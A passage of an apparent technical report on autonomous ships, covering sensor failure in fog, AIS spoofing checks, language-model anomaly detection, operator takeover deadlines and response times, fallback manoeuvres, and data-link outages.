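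This is strong evidence for the mechanism in the fog example, though it comes from only two recordings. The case was also easy, because a lidar's range and a radar's blind sector are known in advance. A camera's range in fog can change within minutes, so the ship has to keep measuring it.

### How much a camera loses in haze

Feng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions*, measured how ship detection declines with visibility. They rendered the same simulated scenes in different densities of haze, producing 12,312 images, and tested a detector trained on real pictures from Singapore. They also tried six programs that remove haze from images, of which IPC helped most in thick haze. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and both missed ships and false detections lower them.

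| Visibility | Score on the hazy images | Score after haze removal with IPC |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 m | 0.695 | 0.703 |
| 2,000 m | 0.587 | 0.681 |
| 1,000 m | 0.466 | 0.622 |
| 800 m | 0.424 | 0.588 |
| 500 m | 0.156 | 0.451 |
| 300 m | 0.078 | 0.314 |

The detection score falls gradually as visibility drops to 800 metres, then falls sharply below that. A single "fog" setting would therefore be too pessimistic at 1,000 metres or far too optimistic at 300. Haze removal helped a good deal, but even with the best program, the score at 300 metres was lower than the score for untreated images at 800. Another program, SGIF-PFF, made detection slightly worse at 300 metres.

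These scores are not detection probabilities, so they can't replace the 95 and 10 per cent in the fog example. They also come from simulated haze. A shipowner would need the same kind of table from real images, broken down by the size and distance of the boat.

Haze removal can also make the ship overestimate how far its camera can see. Feng and colleagues removed the haze from an image taken in 1,300 metres of visibility, then applied a common measure of fog density. The cleaned image scored as if visibility were almost 3,000 metres, but distant ships were still much less distinct than in a real 3,000-metre scene. The ship should therefore use the original image to check visibility.

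### Checking the sensors against each other

The simplest health checks detect when a sensor has stopped working. Signs of this include a frozen camera image, a radar that shows no echo even from a nearby headland, and a satellite navigation receiver that picks up too few satellites. These checks don't detect when a camera is working properly but fog is blocking its view.

The ship can test its camera on vessels whose positions it already knows. Suppose radar and AIS agree on three ships within the camera's normal range, but the camera detects none of them. A camera that detected 95 per cent of vessels would miss all three by chance only about once in 8,000 times, so the software should stop using its clear-weather detection rate. The test overestimates how well the camera detects small boats, because ships with AIS are mostly larger. It also cannot be done when no other vessels are nearby.

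*Maritime situational awareness using adaptive multi-sensor management under hazy conditions* (Prasad, Prasath and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a ship measure the weather and adjust how much weight it gives each sensor. Liu and colleagues still list weighting by current reliability as a direction for research, partly because sensors degrade at different times and produce conflicting or missing data. In a marina in Cyprus, the tracker in *Adaptive Entropy-Driven Sensor Selection* (2026) switched between camera and lidar, using whichever reduced its uncertainty more. This works if the software has a realistic model of each sensor. If it used a clear-weather model in fog, it would treat an empty camera image as reliable evidence that nothing was there.

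Disagreement between sensors can reveal a fault, but the software has to work out which sensor is wrong. A radar echo without an AIS signal is normal for a small boat. An AIS signal without an echo suggests a false broadcast or a radar fault. Prasad and colleagues proposed sorting unmatched objects into false alarms, small craft and fixed structures, which is sensible. They also gave AIS the highest weight because it could be "deemed as extremely reliable", but that assumption is now out of date given the spoofing figures.

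Radar is especially useful for detecting spoofing because it measures range and bearing from the ship itself, without satellites. If one vessel's AIS position differs from its radar echo, that vessel's equipment is probably at fault. If every AIS position differs from the radar, the ship's own position may be false, or someone may be spoofing the whole area. The ship can then check its position by comparing radar echoes from the coast and the depth under its keel with the chart.

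A test for sudden jumps in position would miss a gradual attack. If a false signal moved the reported position sideways by half a metre per second, no single change would look odd, but after half an hour the error would be 900 metres. Stricter tests find more attacks but also raise more false alarms. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) searched AIS data for signs of spoofing and found recurrent patterns around Kaliningrad, but its rules also flagged events near Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may have been ordinary data errors.

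### Scenes unlike anything before

All these tests concern objects and sensors that the designers thought of. A burning quay or a raft of drifting containers may pass every one of them. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built a detector for such cases and tested it on drones and simulated vehicles. It works as follows:

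1. Before the trip, a language model converts descriptions of normal scenes into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the descriptions have similar meanings.
2. During the trip, the software does the same with the current scene and finds the most similar one in store. The less similar that best match is, the higher the anomaly score.
3. To set the threshold, the software scores each normal scene against all the others and picks the value that 95 per cent of them stay below.
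4. A scene above the threshold goes to a larger, slower language model, which judges whether it is dangerous or merely odd.

The first stage became more accurate mainly as the stored scenes covered more kinds of object and situation. Adding more examples of the same kinds helped less. A ferry may therefore not get much better at recognising what is unusual by crossing the same harbour for another thousand hours.

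In a simulated air-taxi test of the second stage, GPT-4 detected 89 per cent of dangerous anomalies and raised false alarms on 10 per cent of harmless ones when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. Without written reasoning, the figures were 65 and 6 per cent. These error rates are dated, because much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4. The reasoning took about 19 seconds on average, during which a ship at 12 knots travels about 120 metres. That delay is long for a drone but acceptable for a ship that detects the anomaly a mile away.

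*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) adapts the first stage to ship cameras. The detector serves as the alarm for a system that picks a cautious manoeuvre while the ship waits for an operator. A model summarised each image in one sentence, and the software compared that sentence with those for 1,000 normal images. The detector caught all ten test anomalies, which were edited images, and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of 100 normal ones.

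Christensen and colleagues stress how small the test was. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The false alarm rate of 4 per cent is close to the 5 per cent expected from the threshold. Because the system processes one image every one or two seconds, that rate would mean 72 to 144 alarms an hour, probably in clusters because successive images are alike. That is far too many for an operator, so the ship would need the slower second stage or a rule that several images in a row must look unusual before the ship calls for help.

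The detector also measures how unfamiliar a scene is, not how dangerous it is. If the stored scenes include fog, the detector treats a foggy image as normal even when the camera can detect almost nothing in it. If the one-sentence summary leaves out a small boat, the boat has no effect on the score.

### Are the probabilities right?

Software is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. About 80 per cent of the tracks to which it gives an existence probability of 0.8 should be real objects. If only 60 per cent are, the software is overconfident, and any rule that uses its probabilities to decide when to call the control centre will produce too many or too few calls.

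Engineers check the probabilities a ship assigns to its tracks by grouping past tracks by probability and comparing each group with what was really there. Larsen and Mathiassen had accurate satellite loggers on every moving vessel in their recordings. A ship in service doesn't have that data, but it can compare its earlier estimates with what it sees later, because a doubtful echo at three miles often turns out to be a clearly visible trawler at one. These records are biased, though, because a ship that turns well away from an echo may never find out what it was.

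Good calibration on average can also hide bad calibration in fog. Suppose that in 10,000 cases the software is 99 per cent sure there is no boat, and it is wrong in 100 of them, so its overall calibration is perfect. If 200 of the cases were in fog and 40 of the errors occurred there, it was wrong 20 per cent of the time in fog and only 0.6 per cent of the time otherwise. Engineers therefore need separate results for each kind of weather. Liu and colleagues report that most public maritime datasets come mainly from clear weather, so there is less data for checking calibration in bad weather, when the check matters most.

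### Confident and wrong

A ship can only estimate uncertainty about objects on its list. Once the software has deleted a boat's track, it no longer has an ellipse or existence probability for that boat. It also has neither for a boat that no sensor ever detected. In both cases, the display would show open water and the ship would not call for help.

A partial remedy is to record where the sensors could have detected something, as well as what they detected. Suppose a patch of sea has a 2 per cent chance of containing a small boat and the sensors find nothing. If they would have detected a boat 95 per cent of the time, the remaining chance is 0.1 per cent. If they would have detected it only 10 per cent of the time, the chance is still 1.8 per cent. A display that shows only tracked objects looks the same in both cases. With a map of coverage, the software could check whether its planned course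 crosses water that the sensors have not adequately searched. The method again depends on realistic detection probabilities.

A separate monitor can catch other errors if it works differently from the main system. For the tow, a simple rule might be enough. If one vessel follows another on the same course and at the same distance for ten minutes, the monitor would treat them as connected until something shows otherwise. A second program could look for the special lights and shapes that towing vessels carry. Dittmann and colleagues' comparison of expected with actual traffic might also help, but only if the two vessels do something that separate vessels would not.

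Two detectors that each miss 5 per cent of boats would together miss only 0.25 per cent if their errors were independent. But if fog makes both miss the same boats, they could together miss the full 5 per cent. Two cameras are therefore a weak check on each other in fog, and so are two programs trained on the same clear-weather pictures. Radar is a better check on a camera, and a depth sounder on a satellite receiver.

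An operator can provide another independent check only if the screen shows more than the software's tracks. From the tracks alone, the operator would see the same two vessels and the same gap between them. With the original radar and camera pictures, an experienced mariner might recognise the tow. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, report that stress increases and decisions suffer when the operator's picture of a situation differs from the system's. They add that opaque models such as neural networks make it hard for operators to understand what a system is doing. An operator who disagrees with the display therefore needs a way to find out why it shows what it does.

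A ship may not call for help when its software is confident in a wrong picture, so operators also need to check the ship when it hasn't called. Routine checks would catch only some errors in time. In the fog case, a stationary boat is 15 minutes away when its echo first appears, so an operator who checked every half hour would have an even chance of checking before the ship reached it. Random checks would also measure how often the software is confidently wrong, which can't be determined from a record of support calls. If operators checked 300 randomly chosen scenes in which the ship had not called and found no serious error, they could be 95 per cent confident that such errors affect fewer than about one in a hundred of those scenes. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would require about 3,000 checks with no serious error, including enough in fog.

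## How early must the call be made?

A support call comes in time if the operator can take control before the software runs out of safe options. Rødseth and colleagues express this as a comparison of two times. The response deadline, T<sub>DL</sub>, is the minimum time for which the automation can keep the ship safe in a given situation without human help. The maximum response time, T<sub>MR</sub>, is the longest time an operator needs to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The operator can safely be away from the controls only while

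T<sub>DL</sub> > T<sub>MR</sub>.

If the deadline is four minutes and the operator needs two, the ship can sail itself and call when necessary. If the operator needs five, even a call at the first sign of trouble would be too late, and the ship would end up in its fallback state.

The rule works only if the software can calculate its deadline. Rødseth and colleagues distinguish such software from a simpler kind, which can keep control for some time but can't calculate how long. With the simpler kind, the operator has to stay near the controls and judge how long it is safe to look away.

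### The shortest deadline counts

A ship performs several functions at once, each with its own deadline. The navigation software might be able to cope for four minutes while a failing cooling pump leaves only three minutes of engine power. The ship as a whole then has three minutes, because it can't avoid anything without power. In symbols,

T<sub>DL</sub> = min<sub>j</sub> T<sub>DL,j</sub>(**c**),

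where *j* runs through the functions and **c** is the state of the whole ship and its surroundings. Each deadline has to depend on the whole state because faults in one function affect others. A weak steering pump makes the ship turn more slowly, so it also shortens the navigation deadline, even if the navigation software is working perfectly.

Using only the shortest deadline can be misleading when different people deal with different functions. Suppose navigation has a deadline of four minutes and the navigator ashore needs two, while the machinery has a deadline of 15 minutes and the engineer on call needs 20. The ship seems safe because the navigator can respond within four minutes, but nobody can deal with the machinery in time. It is safer to compare each deadline with the response time of the person who would answer that call.

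*Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (Fjørtoft and Rødseth, 2020) describes how designers could calculate a deadline. They would divide the voyage into states, estimate the shortest time the ship could take to pass from each state to the next, and add up these times along every path from the present state to a fallback. The smallest total is the deadline. In the paper's example, the fallback is a full stop, and the states depend on visibility and on how closely and how soon another vessel will pass. If the predicted passing distance falls below one nautical mile, the ship enters a collision-avoidance state. If the conflict gets worse, it enters a third state, in which the deadline is usually shorter.

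The method doesn't work when nobody knows in advance whether the software can handle a situation. A planner looking for a way through a fishing fleet may find one in two seconds or never, so there is no definite planning time to add to the total. Fjørtoft and Rødseth suggest either having the ship call if the planner has found nothing after a set time, say 30 seconds, or putting the operator in charge before the ship reaches the fleet. Either makes the deadline definite, but the ship will sometimes call for help with traffic that the software could have handled.

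### A boat two miles ahead

Suppose an autonomous ship making 12 knots detects a boat two nautical miles ahead, coming towards it at 8 knots. The ship must act by the time the boat is 0.6 miles away. The two are closing at 20 knots, so the deadline is

T<sub>DL</sub> = (2 − 0.6) ÷ (12 + 8) = 0.07 hours, or 4.2 minutes.

If the ship slows to 6 knots, the closing speed falls to 14 knots and the deadline becomes 6.0 minutes. This assumes the ship slows instantly. If it slowed steadily over two minutes, the deadline would be 5.6 minutes.

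If the ship calls when it detects the boat, the controller that Rødseth and colleagues designed for the sheltered-water transit would switch from automatic navigation to its transfer mode and keep steering for up to 4.2 minutes. The controller returns to idle if the operator takes over after three minutes, but starts the fallback if the operator hasn't taken over by the end of the 4.2 minutes.

The deadline therefore ends when the fallback must begin, which may be before the last moment a skilled operator could turn clear. If the ship needed 0.9 miles to stop safely, the deadline would be 3.3 minutes.

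At 20 knots, the gap shrinks by a third of a mile every minute, so the ship has to call while the gap is still at least 0.6 miles plus a third of a mile for each minute of response time.

| Who answers | Assumed response time | Distance at which the ship must call |
|---|---|---|
| An operator already watching this ship | 10 seconds | 0.7 miles |
| An operator in the centre, busy with other tasks | 2 minutes | 1.3 miles |
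| A crew member elsewhere on board, possibly asleep | 10 minutes | 3.9 miles |
| The same, on a slower estimate | 20 minutes | 7.3 miles |

The first three response times are upper limits that Fjørtoft and Rødseth give as examples, based on experience with conventional ships. The fourth comes from Rødseth and colleagues, who allow 20 minutes to wake the crew and get them to the controls. The two papers differ by a factor of two even though they share an author, so these figures are rough. The ship detects the boat at two miles, which leaves an operator in the centre about two minutes to spare. A sleeping crew member could not take over in time even if the ship called as soon as it detected the boat.

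### Why fog shortens the deadline

In fog, radar may still detect a large vessel at the usual distance, but without a clear camera picture the software may accept a small boat's faint echo much later. The next table gives the deadline for the same oncoming boat when the software accepts it at shorter distances.

| Distance at detection | Deadline at 12 knots | Deadline at 6 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 miles | 4.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
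| 1.5 miles | 2.7 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| 1.0 mile | 1.2 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| 0.8 miles | 0.6 minutes | 0.9 minutes |

Halving the detection distance from two miles to one cuts the operator's time to respond by more than two-thirds, because the ship still needs the last 0.6 miles to act. An operator who needs two minutes would be too late, even if the ship had already slowed to 6 knots. If the ship had stopped, the operator would have only three minutes, because the boat is still approaching at 8 knots. Fog also makes the software less certain about more of its tracks, so the ship is most likely to need help when the operator has the least time to respond.

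Calling as soon as the fog arrives shortens the operator's response time, though it doesn't lengthen the deadline. An operator who is already watching the ship might need ten seconds to respond instead of two minutes, and a deadline of 1.2 minutes would then be long enough.

Some evidence on whether fog also slows people's reactions comes from cars. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* describes a driving-simulator experiment with 30 people and 18 scenarios. Drivers took 3.1 seconds on average to react to a takeover request, and visibility had no significant effect on that time. If the same were true of ship operators, fog would give them less time to respond but would not slow their response. But the drivers mostly had to brake or accelerate behind another car, and an operator who has to interpret a faint radar echo may well take longer in fog.

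### When the deadline itself is uncertain

The 4.2-minute deadline also depends on the boat's speed, which the ship must estimate. Two radar fixes a minute apart, with the errors assumed earlier, leave that speed uncertain by about 2.3 knots. Allowing for twice that error, the boat could be making between 3.4 and 12.6 knots, which would give deadlines of 5.4 and 3.4 minutes respectively. Since T<sub>DL</sub> is a minimum, the software should use 3.4 minutes.

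Tracking the boat for longer would improve the estimate but leave the operator less time. Comparing fixes two minutes apart instead of one would halve the error in the speed. By then, though, the boat would be a third of a mile closer and the cautious deadline only 2.9 minutes away, so the operator would have half a minute less than if the ship had called at once.

A strict minimum would also have to cover anything the boat might do next. If the boat sped up to 20 knots, the ship would have 2.6 minutes, and a faster boat would leave less. Designers therefore have to decide which manoeuvres are likely enough to count, since counting all of them will make the ship call about every boat in sight, and some deadlines will be too long if only the most likely course counts.

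### How long people really take

There are few measurements of takeovers on ships. Shyshova, Gadhavi and colleagues (2024) studied them on simulated, highly automated inland vessels. According to Christensen and colleagues, the results suggest a takeover can be expected to last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. These were first results, and real traffic is more complicated, so 20 seconds is better read as a lower limit than as a value for T<sub>MR</sub>.

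Hornig, Moser and colleagues (2024), in *Three-Stage Predictive Warning System for Human Takeover in Automated Inland Vessels*, used the same experiments to choose a preparation time of 40 seconds. They added five seconds because their software checks the situation only every five seconds, and another five for the calculation. Their simulated vessel, 105 metres long and moving at 2.5 metres per second, travels 125 metres in those 50 seconds. The software works out where the vessel will be when the shipmaster is ready and looks for a safe path from there, because a path that is open now may have closed by then.

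Hornig and colleagues tested this in computer simulations of a head-on meeting, an overtaking manoeuvre and a blocked fairway, using the banks of a stretch of the Rhine. In each case the warning came before the danger. The tests show that the calculation works if 40 seconds is enough, but no person took part, so they don't show whether it is. The software assumes that the vessel can only steer, which adds some margin because a real shipmaster could also brake. It allows for errors with a fixed safety zone around the vessel, but the researchers left sensor uncertainty to future work.

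For seagoing ships, the closest evidence comes from masters whom junior officers have called to the bridge. A crewed ship is autonomous from its master's point of view, since it sails without the master's involvement until the officer on watch needs help. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) used this comparison in an online survey of 47 master mariners. Thirty-eight of them had been called in an emergency, on average about 11 times each over their careers. The most common reasons for the calls were the threat of collision (44 per cent), technical faults (25 per cent), heavy traffic (21 per cent) and bad weather (14 per cent).

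The masters estimated they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. Wróbel and colleagues also asked about two particular emergencies.

| | Most recent emergency call | Most stressful call |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond | 3.2 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| Average time available | 10.3 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

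On average, then, the masters had at least five minutes to spare, but an average doesn't show how often someone had too little time. The longest emergency response anyone reported was ten minutes, more than the average time available in the most stressful cases. Nine masters said they needed five minutes, in which a container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 miles. More experienced masters did not report shorter times, so a control centre could not count on faster responses by hiring senior people.

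These figures are recollections, and people are poor at remembering how long they took under stress. The figures may also include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a console would not have to make. Wróbel and colleagues asked for the time needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation, which suggests that the answers include the walk, but they say in their discussion that the answers leave it out.

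A master who reaches the bridge can question the officer who called, but a remote operator would lose that chance. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters rated the officer's handover as effective and one rated it as ineffective. For the messages and alarms from the bridge equipment, 18 chose effective and 11 ineffective. A remote operator has to start with those messages and alarms. Subtracting the master's walk to the bridge from the three minutes could therefore give too short a response time, and the survey does not show by how much.

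Research on cars has produced far more data. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover studies, found average times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers already sit at the controls and can see the road, so these times are of little use for ships. The spread is more useful. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which takeovers without time pressure lasted from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses. Using the average as T<sub>MR</sub> would therefore be wrong for many of those drivers.

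No one can measure the true maximum response time, because the next operator may always be slower. The designer has to choose a time that, say, 99 per cent of responses will meet, and rely on the fallback for the rest. To be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of responses are no longer than the longest one observed, a company would have to time about 300 takeovers under real working conditions, including when the operator is busy with another ship as the call arrives. The time available also affects how well people take over. Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 20 seconds and 60 seconds led to materially different outcomes.

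If the data link fails, an operator ashore can't take control, and T<sub>MR</sub> has no upper limit. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, concluded in a study of remote navigation on inland waterways that a competent operator has to stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as automation that can hold a safe position or track.

### When a call comes too early

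The two-time condition sets only the latest moment for a call, so on its own it would let the ship call about every vessel as soon as it appeared on the radar. If the ship detected an oncoming coaster at six miles, the operator would have 16 minutes but would probably find nothing to decide yet. With a speed estimate as rough as the one above, the coaster's predicted position at the time the ship had to act would be uncertain by more than a kilometre. The coaster might also turn off towards a harbour, or give way as normal. The operator would have to watch it for a quarter of an hour or go back to other work and wait for a second call.

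An early call makes more sense when the need for a person is predictable. *Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch* (Hochgeschurz, Dalinger and Motz, 2021) separates expected from unexpected takeovers on a ship that sails itself for up to eight hours while an officer on board does other things. If the automation can't handle shallow water, the officer knows from the voyage plan when the ship will get there and can come to the bridge in good time. In the paper's design, the officer first checks that the ship isn't in the middle of a manoeuvre, then goes through the master's orders, the state of the equipment, the traffic and the checklists before taking control.

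Hochgeschurz and colleagues developed a procedure for unexpected takeovers, such as when a vessel fails to give way, starting from how an officer calls the master. The person taking over gets control near the beginning, and most of the formalities wait until the danger is over. This should shorten the response, but the procedure was based on four interviews and three workshops, and they did not time anyone using it.

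When it is unclear whether the ship will need help, it can give notice before it requests a takeover. Hornig and colleagues' warning system has a yellow level, at which the shipmaster should be ready to take over, and a red level, at which the shipmaster should do so immediately. Yellow appears when the vessel would have to leave its planned path to stay safe, or when its outer safety margin is no longer clear. Red appears when the software can't find a path that keeps the inner safety zone clear. In the simulated head-on meeting, yellow appeared long before red.

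The ship could notify the operator when it detects the boat at two miles, then demand a takeover 2.1 minutes later, at 1.3 miles. The operator could use those two minutes to look at the radar and perhaps call the boat by radio, and would then need less time to take over. If the boat turned away before then, the notice would have interrupted the operator only briefly. Hornig and colleagues' simulations had no shipmaster to warn, so how much time such a notice saves is still a guess.

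## What does the ship do until someone takes over?

Until an operator takes over, the ship still depends on the software that made the support call. Rødseth and colleagues' controller starts a fallback only when the response deadline passes. A ship could instead begin a cautious manoeuvre, such as slowing down, as soon as it calls. Slowing down would give the operator more time, as it did with the boat two miles ahead, and the operator could speed up again if there was no danger.

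In a risk study, EMSA, the European Union's maritime safety agency, describes the fallback state as "safe(r)". The qualification is useful because a manoeuvre that is safe in one place can be dangerous in another.

| Manoeuvre | Where it usually works | Where it creates danger |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Fog or heavy traffic, with room astern | Close ahead of another ship; in strong wind or current, where a slow ship steers badly |
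| Stop and drift | Open water without traffic | In a traffic lane, or upwind of a shore |
| Hold position with thrusters | Sheltered water; near a person overboard | Next to a fire; in wind or current too strong for the thrusters |
| Turn away | A hazard in a known place, with clear water to one side | Undetected boats or shallows on that side |
| Anchor | Shallow water with a seabed that holds the anchor | Deep water, narrow channels, traffic lanes, above cables |
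| Continue on course | Open sea; when another vessel has to give way | Towards an unidentified object, or into worsening conditions |

### Stopping is not always safe

A cargo ship at 12 knots can't stop at once, and in the earlier example it needed 0.9 miles. Once stopped, a ship with one propeller and one rudder generally can't hold its position and will drift, because a rudder needs water flowing past it to work. If rocks lie a mile downwind, a ship drifting at one knot will reach them in an hour, or in half an hour at two knots. The software should therefore work out this second deadline before it stops the ship.

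A stopped ship also has duties to other traffic. Under the COLREGs, a ship that has stopped without anchoring is still under way, so it must keep clear of a vessel crossing from its starboard side. A ship unable to manoeuvre can show lights or shapes that signal others to keep clear. A ship with a working engine and rudder probably could not use these signals just because its software could not determine what to do.

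Ships astern are another hazard. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines cars that brake when their data link fails. A driver close behind cannot anticipate this braking. Ships usually follow at greater distances, but they take much longer to stop, and a narrow channel may leave no room to pass.

Even slowing down can mislead another crew. Suppose the coaster from the earlier example does give way, turning to pass half a mile behind the autonomous ship. If the ship then slows from 12 knots to 6 as a precaution, it falls another 0.1 miles behind its expected position every minute, and the half-mile gap is gone after five minutes. Keeping its course and speed would have been more cautious.

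Turns carry a similar risk. The COLREGs call for turns large enough for other ships to notice, so a series of five-degree corrections is a poor fallback. They also call for a ship in fog to avoid turning to port for a vessel forward of its beam, unless it is overtaking that vessel. A planner that looked only for the most open water might turn to port anyway.

Holding position is most useful when the ship has a reason to stay, such as a person overboard. *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* (Costa, Bram and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise with MF Estelle, a small automated ferry in Stockholm. When a dummy went overboard, the ferry held position nearby, then stayed about 50 metres from the rescue area while firefighters recovered the dummy. The firefighters estimated that a rescue boat would take about 15 minutes to arrive, or up to 45 if crews were busy, so a fallback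 that is safe for only five minutes would not be enough.

IMO recommends assessing the risks of every fallback state and, where the assessment shows a need, having more than one independent fallback available at any time. A ship might slow down first, hold position if nobody answers, and anchor if its thrusters can't keep it there. The record attached to its safety certificate should state the sequence, if there is one. Avoiding one collision should not create another intolerable risk.

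### Letting a model choose the manoeuvre

A fixed order of fallbacks takes no account of what the ship is looking at. Holding position beside an ordinary quay may be sensible, but beside a burning one it is not. Christensen and colleagues therefore built Semantic Lookout, in which a vision-language model, a program that interprets images and answers in text, chooses one manoeuvre after an alert. Simpler software first limits the choice to paths that appear safe:

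1. The system takes one image from the forward camera, and an image-recognition program marks which parts of it are water.
2. The software generates straight paths ahead of the bow. It discards any that leave the water or come within 40 pixels of anything else, then numbers up to 15 of the remaining paths.
3. The model receives the image with these paths drawn on it. It describes what it sees, why that matters and what to do, in up to 15 words each, and picks a path or option 0, which is to hold position.
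4. The software fixes the chosen path to its real location, so that it doesn't shift if the vessel moves while the model is working. The vessel follows the path at one knot.
5. The operator can intervene with a joystick at any time.

If the model produces no output in time, produces unusable output or has no path to choose from, the vessel holds position and notifies the control centre. Any manoeuvre the model does choose is short and leaves the voyage plan unchanged, because under the MASS Code the master should approve any change to that plan.

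The joystick does not cut out the automation all at once. The thrusters receive a blend of two commands:

thrust = (1 − α) × automation + (0.5 + 0.5α) × operator,

where α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a set transition time once the operator moves the joystick. The operator's command has half its full weight from the first touch, but the automation's command starts at full weight. If the two pushed equally hard in opposite directions, the automation would prevail until α reached one third. The blend makes the handover smoother, and control reverts to the automation if the signal fails partway through. A designer would still have to show that it meets IMO's recommendation of an immediate override.

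### How well did it choose?

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on 40 harbour scenes filmed from milliAmpere, a five-metre research vessel. Ten showed the flag that warns of divers below, ten a person in the water, ten a fire, and ten a sign such as "keep out". The flags and people were real, but an image-editing model added the fires and signs.

The researchers first tested whether 21 configurations of ten models understood the scenes. GPT-5 compared each model's text with a description written by a person. Half the score was for recognising the hazard, a quarter for explaining why it mattered and a quarter for suggesting a suitable action. A version of GPT-5 that took 30 seconds scored highest, at 0.87 out of 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six seconds, so the extra time improved the score only slightly. GPT-5 graded the answers without being told which company's model had written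 each one, but it could still have favoured wording like its own.

The models were much better at recognising large, obvious hazards. About 64 per cent of the answers on diver flags fell in the lowest quarter of all scores, compared with 1 per cent of those on fires. Some of the poor answers still gave plausible advice, such as slowing down or keeping clear, without identifying the hazard. An operator could easily conclude from this advice that the model had understood the scene.

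Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people rated each image, marking every option they would accept and the one they thought best. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60 per cent of them accepted it, and up to three options could count as best.

| Method | Chose an acceptable option | Chose one of the best options | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning setting | 68% | 48% | 16 seconds |
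| GPT-5, minimal reasoning setting | 60% | 40% | 7 seconds |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | None |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | None |

For the two GPT-5 rows, the software queried the model three times and used the majority choice, or held position if there was no majority. The better version beat the simple rules, but in 13 of the 40 scenes it chose something that too few people accepted. With so few scenes, its true success rate could plausibly be from 52 to 80 per cent. When the researchers told the model to prefer moving over holding position, its share of acceptable choices fell from 68 to 59 per cent.

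Holding position was rated unacceptable in 22 of the 40 scenes, even for a tiny, slow vessel in a sheltered harbour. This matters for any ship whose only fallback is to stop. Christensen and colleagues deliberately chose difficult scenes, so the share would probably be lower in everyday traffic. The raters also saw only a single forward view, and a mariner with radar might have judged some scenes differently.

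The researchers simulated the chosen manoeuvre for a minute in each of the ten fire scenes. On average, the vessel ended up 3.5 metres further from the fire. Keeping course would have brought it 4.3 metres closer, and going to starboard 2.9 metres closer. Much of the average gain came from one scene, in which the vessel ended up 19.5 metres further away. The other nine averaged only about 1.7 metres. These distances also don't account for the time the model took to choose a manoeuvre.

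### On the water

The field trial had five runs with a diver flag on a buoy. In the run that Christensen and colleagues describe in detail, GPT-5 recognised the flag and chose a path down the middle of the channel, away from the buoy. The operator then took over from the control centre and brought the vessel to a dock. The model took about 30 seconds to respond, and a ship at 12 knots would cover 185 metres in that time.

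The researchers triggered each alert by hand. The trial did not include their anomaly monitor, which had caught all ten edited images in a separate small test. The runs therefore show that the vessel can get from an alert to a takeover, but not that it would have raised the alert itself.

The same runs were also a study of five operators. Three had never driven a boat, and the other two had boating experience but had never steered a boat remotely. All five recognised the problem to some extent, took over without a collision and reached the dock. However, several were unsure whether the automation was already acting or only suggesting an action. This could be dangerous because an operator who thinks the vessel is waiting for approval may not expect it to move. The participants came from within the organisation and faced one hazard on one vessel, so their success is weak evidence of how a professional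 responsible for several ships would cope.

Semantic Lookout is mainly a way to handle strange but visible hazards at low speed. It assumes that the vessel starts from rest, chooses only among straight paths ahead and doesn't revise its choice. It uses no radar, and the researchers did not test it at night, in rain or in glare. In the fog case, its input image would show only fog. Much stronger models have since replaced those tested and would probably recognise more diver flags, but they could not detect hazards hidden by the fog either. Christensen and colleagues propose adding radar, lidar and thermal cameras, and having a fast model repeatedly re-examine the scene while a slower one runs if time allows.

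### When the ship cannot call

A ship that loses its data link needs a plan that works without the shore. Semantic Lookout does not yet provide one, because the tested models ran on their developers' servers. If the ship lost its internet connection, it would hold position whatever the camera showed. Semantic Lookout suggests smaller models that could run in the control centre or on board, but only a model on board would still work if the link failed.

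A link can also fail while an operator is dealing with a problem. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical case in which an operator sees that a remotely controlled ship is about to collide with another vessel, and the link fails before the operator can act. The ship switches to autonomous operation but doesn't follow the COLREGs, and several people on the other vessel die. The case shows why the software should keep its own avoidance plan up to date even while a person is steering.

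A single outage can affect many vessels at once. In August 2025, a global failure of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen uncrewed US Navy vessels floating off California for almost an hour during a test, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Marine Link (2026). If a similar outage stopped two dozen cargo ships in a busy strait, they would be a far greater danger to others, and no operator could reach any of them. A backup has to use a different network, because a second Starlink antenna on each vessel would fail in the same outage.

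A link can also become too slow without failing. Wilkins, in *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*, quotes a finding that Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". Fog over a busy area could cause that kind of load, because many ships would call and send video at the same time. IMO recommends deciding in advance which data should get through when capacity falls. Alarms, positions and radar tracks need far less capacity than video, so a sensible scheme would send them first.

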